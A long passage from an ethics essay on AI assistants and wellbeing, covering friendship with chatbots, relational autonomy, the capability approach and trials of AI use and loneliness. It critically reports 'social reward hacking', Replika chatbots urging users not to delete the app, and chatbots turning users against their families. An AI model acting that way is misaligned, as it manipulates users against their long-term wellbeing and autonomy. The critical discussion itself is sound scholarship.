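Friendship also involves being needed. A friend asks for help moving a sofa or wants to talk about her divorce on an evening when one would rather watch television. Manzini and colleagues quote a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who likes having a companion without baggage or ego, and without family or friends to deal with. But these inconveniences come from the other person having a life of her own. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) similarly argue in *The Intercepted Self* that a human secretary has her own position in the world,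 while an AI assistant exists only in relation to the user's position.

The argument is valid, but it has limits. It is about replacing friends, so it gives no reason to object when an assistant helps four busy people find an evening to meet. It also doesn't show how much friendship matters compared with other parts of wellbeing, and a hedonist would reject the fourth premise. Some valuable relationships also don't fit Aristotle's description. A newborn doesn't return his mother's goodwill, though he does have a welfare of his own for her to care about.

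### Whether an AI could be a friend

VanderWeele and Teubner argue that real relationships involve mutual affection and care, and that people who try to outsource their relationships to technology give up part of their flourishing. They want developers to discontinue most or all relational chatbots, products that offer friendship or romance. VanderWeele repeats this recommendation in *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, which is written for general readers.

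They also predict that such chatbots will leave people less time and motivation to meet others and lead them to expect more sympathy than a real partner can give. They call these effects likely but unproven, and ask for studies of long-term loneliness. A chatbot could fail to be a friend even if none of this happened. Showing that it isn't a friend doesn't justify a ban, since a novel isn't a friend either and people can still find company in one. The case for discontinuing these products therefore depends mostly on whether they displace friends.

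The best defence of bonds with AI starts from the user's experience. Kirk and colleagues argue that such a relationship is significant mainly because the user perceives it as one, and that whether the AI feels anything is largely irrelevant. Unreturned attachments to other people, such as a fan's to a singer, also affect how people behave and feel. Some users of AI companions report feeling less lonely, and Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that support from these companions can help prevent suicide. Manzini and colleagues add that a person may want a bond with an assistant precisely because it isn't human. Someone ashamed of a gambling debt, for example, may be relieved to talk to something that has no opinion of him.

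These are real benefits, but they don't make the bond a friendship. Kirk and colleagues explain why it matters to people without showing that it is good for them, and much of their paper warns of its dangers. A victim of romance fraud also perceives a relationship that changes her life, but when she learns the truth, she concludes that she never had what she thought she had. A user who knows that her companion is a program is in a better position because nobody has deceived her, but she is still attached to something that doesn't care about her. That attachment may do her a lot of good without being a friendship.

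This conclusion assumes that current assistants feel nothing. Manzini and colleagues make the same assumption but take no side on whether an AI could be conscious. If an assistant did care about its user and could itself fare well or badly, the argument from friendship might count in favour of the bond. But then the user would owe the assistant something in return, and the assistant could hardly remain a service that is always available and never needs anything.

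### What makes a bond with an assistant a good one

People can have a good relationship without being friends, as patients and nurses often do. Manzini and colleagues ask what would make a user's relationship with an assistant appropriate, by which they mean only that it isn't inappropriate. Beyond this minimum, they let users decide what sort of relationship they want, if any. They draw four values from relationships between people: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care.

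A relationship fails the test of benefit if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. Flourishing concerns the longer run, so an assistant that always agrees with a man may please him every day and still fail him by giving him no reason to reconsider how he treats his staff. Emotional dependence threatens autonomy, because someone who can't bear to part with an assistant is easy to manipulate. Manzini and colleagues therefore say that developers shouldn't design assistants to create such dependence, for example by having them claim to have missed the user. They suggest borrowing from therapists' professional norms, which combine friendliness with emotional distance.

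Caring for users is mainly the company's duty. In 2023 Replika's maker removed some features, and users said they felt as if they had lost a best friend. People can also depend on an assistant for practical things, such as finding their way around a city. Manzini and colleagues argue that a developer that lets people become this dependent must take steps to protect them if it withdraws the service. They also observe that a relationship that benefits users may still be inappropriate if it leads them to neglect people who depend on them.

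Kirk and colleagues approach the same problem from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. They call for "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other. As someone gets attached to an assistant, both what she wants and how she rates its answers may change. If they do, the developer is trying to serve goals that the assistant has helped change, and is measuring success by ratings that it has also influenced.

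The danger they describe is "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social version, the AI uses social cues to shape the user's preferences and perceptions, gaining longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of her long-term wellbeing. Replika chatbots, for example, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Training for approval can produce such behavior without anyone intending it.

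Kirk and colleagues organize the difficult choices around three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging). An assistant may have to choose between giving a student the answer now and helping her learn to find it herself. It may influence her preferences while helping her decide. It may also comfort her in a way that makes other people seem harder to deal with. Identifying these needs doesn't determine how to weigh them against each other. Kirk and colleagues call for studies of real users over time, because most research has observed only single sessions.

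### Does relational autonomy license paternalism?

Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not overriding people's choices. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that constitutive theories take this protection away from the people who most need it. These theories hold that autonomy consists partly in just social conditions, so oppressed people have less of it however clearly they think. More privileged people then seem better entitled to make decisions, including for the oppressed. Coercion could even appear to make someone more autonomous by forcing new options on her.

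Khader's main example is Lydia, a lawyer and woman of colour who straightens her hair and takes care to seem agreeable. This helps her get good cases but may reinforce the expectation that women like her should do the same. Suppose Lydia asks an assistant to soften an email to a senior partner. An assistant built on a constitutive theory might treat the request as a symptom of oppression and urge her to be blunt. It would be advising her to act as if her office were already fair, and she would bear the consequences if the partner took offence.

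John Christman had already made a related objection in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves* (2004). According to Khader, he complained that some of these theories invalidate the choices of people who choose the "wrong" kinds of lives. A review of his later book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a soldier whose code of honour demands unconditional obedience. Under the theories Christman rejects, the soldier may not count as autonomous even if he has reflected carefully and embraces the code.

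Defenders of constitutive theories have replied to this criticism. Oshana says that social conditions diminish people's autonomy and that describing this does them no harm. Khader answers that philosophers have some choice about how to define autonomy and should consider how people will use the definition. Stoljar says that her theory only requires giving women the freedom to do otherwise, without making them use it. Khader replies that some opportunities are easiest to create by force. Clare Chambers, for instance, has argued for banning breast implants so that women are free of the expectation to have them.

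Mackenzie distinguishes three dimensions of autonomy, which *Relational autonomy* lists as self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization. Opportunities belong to self-determination, so a person can lack them and still govern herself. Khader thinks the distinction helps only if self-governance takes priority when the dimensions conflict. She doubts that Mackenzie can justify that priority without admitting that self-governance is the core of autonomy.

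Khader's argument is persuasive when applied to assistants, which meet many people in bad circumstances and know little about what they would lose by resisting. But it applies only to constitutive theories. Khader exempts causal ones because a person can depend on her friends to develop good judgment and still be entitled to use it. The argument also doesn't challenge the claim that friendship is part of wellbeing. A designer who worries about people's lack of options can call it a lack of opportunity, as Khader recommends, and try to offer more options without treating anyone as less fit to choose.

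### When a relational target does harm

An assistant can respect people's decisions and still harm them by assuming that human contact is good for them. VanderWeele and Teubner suggest that assistants should more often direct users to parents, friends, teachers, counsellors or clergy. This is sensible for most people, but a boy whose father hits him may be in more danger if an assistant encourages him to talk to his parents. An assistant that valued harmony as highly as Tutu does might urge a woman to make peace with a husband who frightens her.

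A violent relationship lacks mutual care, so it isn't a relational good. That answers the philosophical objection, but an assistant often can't tell a violent home from an ordinary quarrel. Wrongly encouraging users to distance themselves from people close to them is also dangerous. VanderWeele and Teubner report that chatbots have turned users against their families, sometimes with disastrous results, and Kirk and colleagues mention chatbots that told people to leave their wives. Asking "Is there someone you trust?" is safer than suggesting a parent, because the user knows things about his home that the assistant doesn't.

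People who are happy alone present a different problem. A retired sailor may see his daughter at Christmas and otherwise prefer to be alone on his boat. If relationships are only part of wellbeing, his life can be very good even though he has few of them. Someone with a hybrid view would add that friendships he didn't want wouldn't benefit him. On either view, an assistant that suggested calling a friend every evening would be annoying and faintly insulting. To decide when to stop, it would have to keep track of whom he sees, which he might reasonably regard as none of its business.

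A target that covers only the user can also burden other people. The newcomer's old friend may have loved their talks but still be glad not to get midnight calls about a failing test. If assistants sent everyone back to their friends and relatives for support, the people who already do most of the listening would probably do more. Contact can lose its point when it becomes a target. A birthday message that an agent wrote and sent to keep up its user's social score would be like the gift the spouse never saw.

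### Help without unwanted dependence

Using a machine lets some disabled people rely less on help from others, which they may want. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analysed 90 papers, selected from 605, on technology and disabled people's social lives. They found that researchers often treated autonomy as doing things without help. Yet many disabled people value help from others, though some find certain kinds of help controlling. One study found that relying on personal assistants could foster belonging for people with intellectual disabilities but also left them vulnerable to the assistants' schedules and attitudes.

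Jang and colleagues propose "relational sovereignty" as a better goal, meaning that disabled people have the authority to decide when to be independent and when to rely on others, and on what terms. A designer then asks whether a person gets to decide how a task is done, rather than whether the person can do it. On this account, dependence means living on terms that others impose, and even someone alone with a device can be dependent. The invented examples below apply the distinction to a blind man who needs to read his post.

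| | Others set the terms | He sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **He uses a machine** | The council replaces his human reader with an app against his wishes | He chooses an app to keep his bank letters private |
| **He gets help from people** | His sister reads the letters when it suits her and comments on his spending | He asks a friend to read him postcards because they both enjoy it |

The sister's visits would score higher than the private app on a simple count of human contact. Jang and colleagues would favour whichever arrangement he chose, provided others respected his terms. They developed this idea by interpreting earlier research, so it is not yet known whether assistants built around it would serve people better. The app would also have to remain available, because if he gives up his human reader and the company then discontinues the app, he will again be living on someone else's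 terms.

Despite its name, relational sovereignty is close to the choice-centered conception, because it gives the person the final say. But it also requires that he can get help from people if he wants it, which depends on others being willing to help. A relational designer can accept relational sovereignty and still think friendship is good for him. His sister may remain an important part of his life, and they may get along better once she stops reading his bank statements.

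### The newcomer's year

Under the relational conception, the newcomer's year was worse than her rating of 9 out of 10 suggests. If friendship is part of her wellbeing, seeing friends half as often is probably a loss, even if she feels no worse. The size of the loss depends on what the evenings were like as well as how many there were, since ten dull parties may matter less than one dinner with her old friend.

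Asking a neighbour about dentists is a small thing, though newcomers often get to know people through such questions. Asking whether she was unfair to her brother mattered more. An old friend who knows them both might have told her that she quarrels with him every Christmas, or might have needed to talk about the friend's own brother. The assistant could give fair advice about the phone call she described, but it had no shared history with either of them. On a causal theory of relational autonomy, she may also have lost some of the people most likely to ask whether she wants to live like this.

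The assistant does fairly well by this standard. It didn't flatter her or try to keep her talking, so there is no sign of social reward hacking. It also isn't clearly responsible for the missing evenings, because moving to a new city could explain many of them. The relational conception gives little direct reason to worry that she can no longer debug a program alone, except that asking colleagues for help might have made some of them friends.

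None of this would have justified refusing to answer her. The assistant could have given its view of the quarrel and added that her brother might like a call, or asked whether anyone on her team had seen the failing test before. If she said she'd rather not, it could have dropped the subject.

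## The capability approach

Suggesting that the newcomer ask her team about a failing test helps only if someone there has time to answer. In the 1970s, Amartya Sen began arguing that economists and philosophers were neglecting facts of this kind. He proposed judging how well a person is doing by what she is really able to do and be. This became the capability approach, and Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version of it.

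### From goods to capabilities

Sen objected to measuring wellbeing by what people own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) retells his example of two people with the same income, one of whom needs a wheelchair. She has to spend much of her money on it, and she still can't enter a building without a ramp. Measuring happiness instead doesn't solve the problem. If she is cheerful by temperament and her able-bodied neighbour is hard to please, a policy of making them equally happy would give the extra money to the neighbour.

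Sen therefore looked at functionings, the things a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or having friends. But functionings also leave out what the person could have done or been instead. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the standard example of two people who eat equally little, one because he is fasting and the other because he has no food. Only the first could have dinner if he wanted it. This real opportunity to eat is a capability. A legal right isn't enough to provide a capability. A woman may have the right to vote but be unable to do so because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

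Conversion factors are whatever helps or hinders people in turning goods into functionings. They can be personal, such as health and literacy, social, such as laws and customs, or environmental, such as distance and climate. A bicycle gives someone in the Netherlands many new opportunities but is little use in a desert.

Sen expressed these ideas in a notation that London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapted to AI, adding a term for social conditions. A person's capability set is

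Q = { f(x; s, c) : x ∈ X, f ∈ F }.

Here x is a bundle of goods from X, the set of bundles she can get, c stands for her characteristics, and s stands for the conditions of her society. f is a way of using the goods, from F, the set of ways open to her. Each choice of x and f produces one combination of functionings, and Q contains every combination she could reach. She can choose x and f, but at the moment of choice she can't change c or s.

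### Two users with the same assistant

Suppose Amal and Bea use the same assistant to study bookkeeping in their spare time. Amal has ten free hours a week. She reads well and learns a chapter in two hours. Her colleagues have dinner together twice a week, for two hours each time. Bea has four free hours a week and no colleagues. She reads slowly and needs four hours for a chapter.

We can write each possible week as (chapters, dinners). Amal can reach 15 combinations, including (5, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2). Bea can reach only (0, 0) and (1, 0). If the company releases a new assistant that halves everyone's learning time, Amal's combinations rise from 15 to 27 and Bea's from two to three. If Bea instead keeps the old assistant but finds colleagues like Amal's, she can reach four.

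The example of the three crime films showed that counting options is a poor measure of freedom. But this comparison doesn't depend on counting, because Amal can do everything Bea can do and more. If each of them learns one chapter this week and sees nobody, their functionings are the same, even though Amal turned down two dinners and Bea was offered none.

Advice also has to suit a person's circumstances before she can use it. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) contains 400 messages from imaginary people with few options, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights groups. The messages imply the obstacle each person faces without stating it. One comes from a doctoral student in the United States who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency visa is useless to her. All 15 models tested scored lower for giving advice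 the person could act on than for understanding the situation, by 24% on average. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest gap, scoring 4.41 out of 5 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice, but it scored only 3.08 for safety.

Another language model gave these scores, although it agreed well with people from the regions concerned on a sample of answers. Each test was also a single message, whereas a real user can reply that a suggestion won't work. Even so, the results suggest that an assistant can understand someone like Bea quite well and still give her advice better suited to Amal.

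### Nussbaum's list, and why Sen wouldn't write one

A capability set includes trivial opportunities, such as choosing between two equally good washing liquids, and harmful ones, such as becoming a hitman, so someone has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She wants governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each capability, after which people can decide whether to use it. Ratti and Graves remark, however, that she leaves the threshold unclear.

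The capabilities an assistant affects most are probably practical reason and affiliation. Practical reason means being able to reflect critically on how to plan one's life. A woman wondering whether to leave her job can use an assistant to test her own plan, or she can ask for a plan and follow it. Affiliation means being able to live with other people and show concern for them, and having the social conditions for self-respect. A shy man might use an assistant to help him write to his cousin, or he might talk to it instead of his cousin. Assistants also affect thought, through education, and control over one's environment, for example by explaining an employment contract.

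In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) interviewed people in Israel and Britain who provided or received welfare services about the list. The sample was small, and they claim no statistical significance. Interviewees broadly agreed with most items, but some doubted that practical reason could be so important when few people seem to achieve it. Wolff and de-Shalit also added a decoy, "complete independence", which meant doing exactly as you wish without relying on anyone's help. Most people rejected or qualified it, and one pointed out that everyone is dependent to some extent. A more popular addition was being able to do good to others. An assistant that needs nothing from its user gives her no chance to do good to it, though it may help her do good to other people.

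Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities. He thought people should decide through public discussion which ones matter, and *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) makes both capabilities and human rights depend on such reasoning. Nussbaum objects in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that the approach can support a theory of justice, and criticism of how societies treat women, only if it names the capabilities that most need protection. Jansson (2015) adds in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’* that Sen's procedure isn't neutral either, because it assumes that deliberation is valuable before anyone has deliberated.

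Sen's worry is more serious when a company writes the list. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but an assistant's users have no vote. Yet even if the company writes no list, training favours some capabilities over others, and users would then find it harder to see which ones. Nussbaum is therefore right that designers need a list. They can meet part of Sen's objection by publishing it and letting outsiders help revise it. According to Advicenow's *Capabilities as fundamental entitlements*, Nussbaum also treats her own list as open to revision.

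### When help counts as assistance

London and Heidari combine a list of basic capabilities that applies to everyone with each person's own idea of a good life. They suggest using Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the list. From the capability set Q, they pick out Q*, the combinations that keep a person above the minimum on every basic capability. They write v for a person's considered values and u for her passing preferences. Because v scores each of her goals separately, success at work can't automatically make up for a ruined family life.

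Her maximal life plans, M(Q, v), are the combinations that no other available combination beats. One combination beats another if it is at least as good for all her goals and better for at least one. If Amal cares about both chapters and dinners, her maximal plans are (5, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2).

An interaction with an AI system is morally permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. Afterwards, Q* is not empty, so she still has some way of living above all the minimums.
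2. For each of her maximal plans, she still has an option that is at least as good for every one of her goals.

Permissible help may still be trivial. A speaker that plays music without a phone adds something to Q, which London and Heidari call a weak benefit. They reserve "assistance" for help that improves a person's basic capabilities or maximal plans. The assistant that halves learning time improves Amal's maximal plans, because her best weeks become (10, 0), (8, 1) and (6, 2).

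But suppose her colleagues get it too, no longer need each other's advice, and drop one of the weekly dinners. Amal's best weeks are now (10, 0) and (8, 1). She used to be able to learn three chapters and attend two dinners, but now she can't attend two dinners in any week, so the change fails the second condition however many chapters she gains. Adding chapters and dinners together would have hidden this loss, since 8 + 1 is more than 3 + 2.

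The second condition is too strict if read literally. London and Heidari count any action that changes a person's goods, characteristics or social conditions as an interaction, so a colleague who ended the dinners by moving to Lisbon would also have acted impermissibly. Parikh (2025) stresses in *A Model for the Capability Approach* that one person's gain in capability can be another's loss, as when a man learns to pick locks and his neighbours become less safe. The condition helps us notice that Amal has lost something, but it doesn't settle whether anyone wronged her.

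London and Heidari use the same model to separate assistance from several kinds of wrong. The examples in this table are invented.

| Relationship | What the other party does | Whose aims it serves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Helps her pursue her own plans | Hers | An assistant helps her prepare for an exam she wants to take |
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts her choices without adequate justification | Hers, as the other party sees them | A company has its assistant hide jobs abroad because it believes people should live near their families |
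| Coercion | Threatens to make her worse off, with no right to do so | Usually the other party's | A company threatens to delete her files unless she shares her contacts |
| Deception | Distorts or withholds information | Usually the other party's | A company has its assistant say that no human adviser is available when one is |
| Exploitation | Uses her unfairly for material gain | The other party's, or a third party's | A company designs its assistant to keep her up late so that she sees more adverts |
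| Domination | Uses power over her to get the choice it wants, whatever her values | The other party's, financial or not | A company selects her news to win her support for a political movement |

People often exploit others, or treat them paternalistically, by coercing or deceiving them. Domination is the broadest category and includes exploitation and unjustified paternalism.

Paternalism is sometimes justified. In an example from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a man chatting on a subway platform absent-mindedly boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. London and Heidari accept this because the friend knows what the man would choose, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and pulling him off does less harm than the wrong train would. An assistant in a conversation can rarely justify paternalism this way, because it usually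 has time to tell the user what she has overlooked. London and Heidari also allow restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending emails when drunk.

The model is a way of thinking clearly about help, and London and Heidari don't intend it as an automatic test. It describes a person at one moment and treats her values as fixed, so it can't account for an assistant that gradually changes what she wants, and it can't easily account for skills that fade.

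### Abilities that last only as long as the service

Two programmers might both be able to repair a program today, one unaided and the other only with an assistant. In the notation, the first programmer's ability belongs to her characteristics, c, while the second's depends on something in her goods, x. Their capability sets may be identical as long as the service works. London and Heidari acknowledge that when people depend on a system for something vital, the dependence itself raises the stakes, because any fault in the system becomes a threat to them.

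Wolff and de-Shalit make security part of wellbeing. They discuss Sen's example of poor families in Bangladesh and West Bengal who collect wild honey in a forest where tigers kill some fifty or more people a year. The collectors can feed their families, but only by taking risks that most people never face. Wolff and de-Shalit therefore ask how well a person is doing in each part of life and how likely she is to be able to sustain it. They represent this as a bar chart in which each bar's height shows the level of a functioning and its width shows how secure that functioning is.

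They advise against multiplying the two. Suppose one programmer repairs eight faults a day with an assistant and none without it, while another repairs five a day unaided. If the assistant works on 95% of days, the first programmer averages 7.6 repairs a day and seems clearly better off, but the average doesn't show that she can't do her job at all on one day in twenty.

Some people have already lost an ability in this way. In *Disability Among Equals*, Wolff (2004) cites the philosopher Anita Silvers on what happened when Microsoft replaced its DOS operating system with Windows. Many visually impaired people relied on screen readers that didn't work with Windows, and they couldn't do their jobs until compatible ones appeared. Wolff points out that they had been vulnerable before the change, although perhaps nobody had noticed.

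An ability that depends on a service is still an ability. For example, people really can see with glasses and cook with electricity. The important questions are how secure the ability is and what happens when it fails. A driver who can't find his way without satellite navigation has usually lost little, because the signal seldom fails, another phone or a passer-by can help if it does, and the worst likely result is a late arrival.

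A surgeon who needs software to show her the edge of a tumour is in a different position from the driver. If the screen freezes during an operation, she has no time to learn to see the edge herself, and her patient may suffer. She also needs a trained eye when the software is working, however reliable it is, because otherwise she can't tell when it has marked healthy tissue. The driver could be in a position closer to hers if he drove an ambulance in the mountains.

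Insecurity in one functioning can also spread to others, which Wolff and de-Shalit call cross-category risk. For example, someone who may lose her job may therefore lose her home. In the inverse kind, a person endangers one functioning by trying to secure another, as the honey collectors do. A junior programmer under pressure might use an assistant to keep her job and so miss the practice that would help her get the next one. Studies of deskilling could show how often this happens. But practice takes time, and it would be foolish to keep up every skill that a machine could replace.

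### Opportunities that need other people

In the capability approach, as in the choice-centered conception, wellbeing depends on people's opportunities instead of their outcomes. On this view, a designer has no reason to treat it as a failure if Amal turns down both dinners. The retired sailor who prefers his boat to company also lacks nothing, as long as he could have company if he wanted it. Someone who thinks friendship is good for people whether or not they want it would disagree.

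Wolff and de-Shalit doubt that the difference between opportunities and outcomes is as important as Sen thought. Rich people who endanger their health by fasting are rare, and governments can usually offer only opportunities, since nobody can guarantee that a citizen eats well without force-feeding him. The harder problem is how much a person should have to give up to use an opportunity. They call an opportunity genuine only if it is reasonable to expect a person to accept what she would lose by using it. In their example, a single mother could take a badly paid full-time job, but then she couldn't see her young children to school. Similarly, an assistant that tells a night nurse about an evening class hasn't given her a genuine opportunity if she would have to give up her shifts to attend.

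The capability approach supports the relational conception because many opportunities depend on other people. Bea has no colleagues to have dinner with, and no improvement to her assistant will change that. A social worker interviewed by Wolff and de-Shalit said that teenage girls who had fled their homes needed to be able to form relationships even to get food or housing. Friendship is part of what Nussbaum calls affiliation, and it also helps people gain other capabilities.

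A person can also easily lose these opportunities through other people's choices, as Amal did when colleagues dropped a dinner. A designer who looked at each user separately would see the colleagues exercising their freedom but might miss what Amal had lost.

### Can anyone measure a capability?

Functionings are more or less observable, but capabilities depend on what a person could have done. Wolff and de-Shalit give the example of someone who can afford a theatre ticket or a good meal, but not both. A single bar chart can't show her capabilities, because she can have either only by giving up the other. Showing them would take a separate chart for every combination she could reach.

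Comparing different people's gains is harder still. Parikh imagines a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a bus line to a nearby city, which would benefit different residents. He proposes to value a capability set C by the best result a person can reach with it, V(C). The gain from adding a bus line b is then

G = V(C + b) − V(C),

which will be small for someone who already has a car. This captures why the same service helps people unequally. But if Amal's favourite week contains no dinners, losing both of them wouldn't reduce V at all. By valuing only the best option, Parikh's measure leaves out the freedom to choose differently, which was Sen's reason for looking beyond functionings.

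In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) says that one thing to consider in a measure of justice is whether the public can understand and verify it. Developers can verify how many people use an assistant much more easily than they can verify what those people could do without it. Another difficulty, raised by Ratti and Graves, is that technology can change what people take a capability to be, as social media has done with personal relationships. If users begin to describe talking to an assistant as seeing a friend, a survey about friendship may miss a loss of human friendship.

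These problems rule out a precise total, but they don't prevent useful checks. A programmer can work without her assistant for an afternoon, and a user can be asked whom she could call if she fell ill. Both checks would give more information about capabilities than a satisfaction rating does. The flourishing questionnaires discussed earlier mostly cover how someone's life is going, so they would need additional questions about what else she could do.

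### What the newcomer could still do

The newcomer sees her friends half as often, which is a change in her functionings. Her capabilities depend on whether she could see them more if she wanted to. If her old friend still answers the phone and her colleagues still go out for lunch, she has lost little opportunity for affiliation and has just used it less. But if the friend has given up on her and the team has stopped helping each other, her opportunities have shrunk. Wolff and de-Shalit note that someone with few friends is also hit harder by losing one, which makes a newcomer especially vulnerable.

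The loss of her debugging skill is easier to judge. She can still repair programs with the assistant, so the capability remains, but it is much less secure. Her job now depends on a service she doesn't control, and she couldn't recover the skill as quickly as a lost driver can ask for directions. Like the surgeon, she also needs some skill of her own to recognize a bad repair, even if her mistakes are less likely to hurt anyone.

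It is harder to say whether the newcomer has lost anything if the service never fails. Wolff considers a honey collector who never learns about the tigers and lives to old age. He thinks the risk still disadvantaged her, but admits that arguments either way are hard to find. The newcomer's case is a little clearer, because her dependence can limit her even while the assistant works. She would have to think carefully before taking a job with an employer that doesn't allow the assistant.

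## Displaced friendships

We can't tell from the newcomer's case whether the assistant or the move is the reason she lost her evenings with friends. An experiment can separate these causes by changing only how people use AI. VanderWeele and Teubner thought relational chatbots probably leave people less time and motivation to meet others, but considered this unproven. Several teams have now tested this idea or similar ones.

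Displacement happens when using an assistant replaces contact with people. A man displaces contact when he talks to a companion chatbot instead of going to the pub, or when he asks an assistant how to bleed a radiator instead of ringing his father. He wasn't looking for company when he asked about the radiator, and he may not notice that he and his father now talk less.

### A month of personal conversations

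The largest experiment took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) describe it in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* They asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the experiment had 12,365 participants.

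The plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out opposing predictions. Daily conversations might help people sort out their worries and get on better with others, or they might encourage brooding and replace company. The researchers asked about loneliness, mood and life satisfaction, as well as how many lunches and dinners people had eaten alone in the past week and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household. Meals are useful to ask about because people can count them. Prati and Senik (2026) found in *Les malheurs du dîneur solitaire* that the number of meals French people share correlates strongly with their happiness, life satisfaction and loneliness.

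Compared with the control group, the people who talked to an AI became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. They ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have missed these changes over the month.

The effects may still be small. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. A change of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of loneliness. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving someone "slightly less inclined to go out".

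His explanation points to a weakness in the design. The control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of thinking about one's problems every day. Keeping a diary might have had the same effect. The participants also talked to an AI because researchers asked them to, whereas most users do so when they feel like it. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants' reports of how often they had them. The solitary dinners are also self-reported, but those reports are less likely to reflect a passing mood.

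CRÉDOC (2026), a research centre that studies living conditions, found that 23% of people under 40 in France already have an AI as a source of psychological support, a friend or a lover.

### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites.

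These people used AI much as the newcomer does. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often to get things done, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two-week group changed compared with the one-day group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if giving up AI had no effect.

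| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Social interactions per day | +0.15 | 0.01 |
| Time spent socializing per day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.02 |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The average gap in time spent socializing was uncertain, but it grew over the two weeks. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

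Zhao and colleagues also asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. Some described seeking out more conversation (18.8%) or having more free time and fewer distractions (9.2%). Another 42.3% had noticed little or no change. So some people had been using AI in place of favours from others, but less screen time may also explain part of the result. The fall in loneliness was larger among people with older accounts, but not among those who used AI for more hours a day. This fits the idea that people gradually lose the habit of asking each other for help.

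The trial has several weaknesses. In the two-week group 86% finished, against 74% in the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed, though adjusting for this gave similar results. Only 81% of those who finished in the two-week group avoided AI completely. All participants had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who rely on it most. They also knew what they were giving up, and some may have expected to feel better for it. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so their estimates of much smaller effects are imprecise.

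Losing an assistant for two weeks also differs from never having had one. Someone who suddenly can't use ChatGPT has to ask another person, which may be a novelty. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that an assistant can take the place of other people when its users only want help with tasks.

### Texting a student or a chatbot

An AI can fail to relieve loneliness without making it worse. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia gave first-semester students one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. According to 404 Media, the researchers instructed Sam to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend.

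UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam felt better right after a conversation, but PsyPost adds that they ended the two weeks just as lonely as the journal writers. This makes the French result harder to interpret. Talking to an AI left students no worse off than writing briefly about themselves each day, so some of the harm in France may have come from the daily attention to personal matters.

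The comparison between Sam and the students wasn't entirely even. Metko notes that the paired students met in person at the start, so each knew someone on campus. That may explain their lower loneliness better than the texting does. But being able to meet, for lunch for example, is also a real advantage of talking to a person.

The chatbot Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when their partner was a person. Li suggests that giving support matters as well as getting it, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Similarly, Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees wanted Nussbaum's list of capabilities to include doing good to others.

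### What happens to people who choose to use chatbots

Other researchers have studied people who use chatbots by choice, which is more realistic than assigning conversations but makes causes harder to identify. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to be lonelier later (summarized in Hedrih, 2026).

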